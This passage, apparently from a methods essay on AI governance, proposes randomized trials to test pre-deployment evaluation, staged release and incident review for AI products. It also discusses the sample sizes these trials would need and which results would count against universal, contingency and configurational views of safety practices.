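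*Principles and Guidelines* treats random assignment as the only credible way to measure the effect of giving people access to AI. Where a trial is impossible, it recommends using the strongest available alternative, such as difference-in-differences or regression discontinuity, and discussing the assumptions explicitly. It reports that when social and behavioural scientists repeat a study, they typically find an effect less than half as large as the original. Halving an effect roughly quadruples the sample needed to detect it, so a researcher who plans a trial around an impressive early result will probably make the trial too small. The guidelines are new, and nobody has yet checked whether following them produces better research.

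### A study for each practice

Each of the three studies below would test a practice in two contexts named in advance, with and without a second condition that the practice may need. All three are feasible in principle, but they would need several companies to cooperate.

In a trial of pre-deployment evaluation, the unit could be a product that a company is about to launch on someone else's model. A cloud provider would recruit the companies and randomly offer half of them a test based on their own documents and users' questions. It would also randomly assign half of the companies in each group to give someone outside the product team the power to delay the launch. The contexts would be companies with and without dedicated safety staff. Auditors who didn't know which group a product was in would read a random sample of its logs and judge whether it made a serious error in its first six months.

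The researchers should count every product in its assigned group, even if the company skipped the test. Otherwise the most careful companies would select themselves into the tested group. If serious errors were as common and the differences as large as in the first example, the study would need about 3,000 products to meet the stricter standard of proof.

To test staged release, researchers should randomise whole updates rather than customers. If a company staged an update for only some customers and the first users revealed a fault, it would repair the update for everyone, so the comparison group would benefit too. Several companies could pool minor updates that they would normally release to all their users at once, and release a random half to 1% of users for a week first. Half of the updates in each group would also have a monitor designed to detect harms named beforehand, while the rest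 would rely on user ratings. The test could compare booking agents, whose mistakes appear quickly, with companion chatbots, whose users may become dependent over months. Auditors would use the same method for every update to estimate the number of seriously harmful conversations in the six months after its release began.

This design would not work for open-weight models, because developers release too few of them and cannot take them back. Matched case studies are probably the best option for those models.

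A test of incident review could randomize product teams rather than individual incidents, since reviewing one incident may prevent others in the same product. Every team would fully review its serious incidents. For minor incidents and near misses, a random third of teams would repair only the immediate fault, a third would hold a full review and recommend changes, and a third would hold a full review and could order changes. The test would compare the effect of review in products that a company builds entirely itself with its effect in products built on another company's model. Auditors would search the logs, instead of relying on staff reports, to count how many faults recurred within six months. What counts as a recurrence would be defined before the repair.

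The next table shows which results would count against each view.

| Practice | Against the universal view | Against the contingency view | Against the configurational view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment evaluation | No useful benefit at companies without safety staff, even with the power to delay | The same proportional benefit with and without safety staff | As much benefit without the power to delay as with it |
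| Staged release | No useful benefit for companion chatbots, even with the monitor | The same proportional benefit for both kinds of product | As much benefit without the monitor as with it |
| Incident review | No useful benefit for products built on another company's model, even when reviewers can order changes | The same proportional benefit for both kinds of product | As much benefit when reviewers can only recommend changes |

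The researchers would have to define a "useful" benefit before they started, and their definition would largely determine how big the study must be. Suppose a practice has no effect in a context where 20% of deployments have a serious incident. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a reduction of a quarter in such incidents, they would need about 2,000 deployments in that context. To rule out a reduction of a tenth, they would need more than 12,000. The universal view would be much easier to refute if a practice did serious harm in some context.

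A result against the contingency or configurational view would apply only to the feature or condition studied. For example, if testing helped just as much without safety staff, its effect could still depend on the form of access. None of these studies could measure whether a practice prevents disasters that happen once a decade. Researchers would have to count near misses instead, and argue separately that whatever prevents near misses also prevents disasters.
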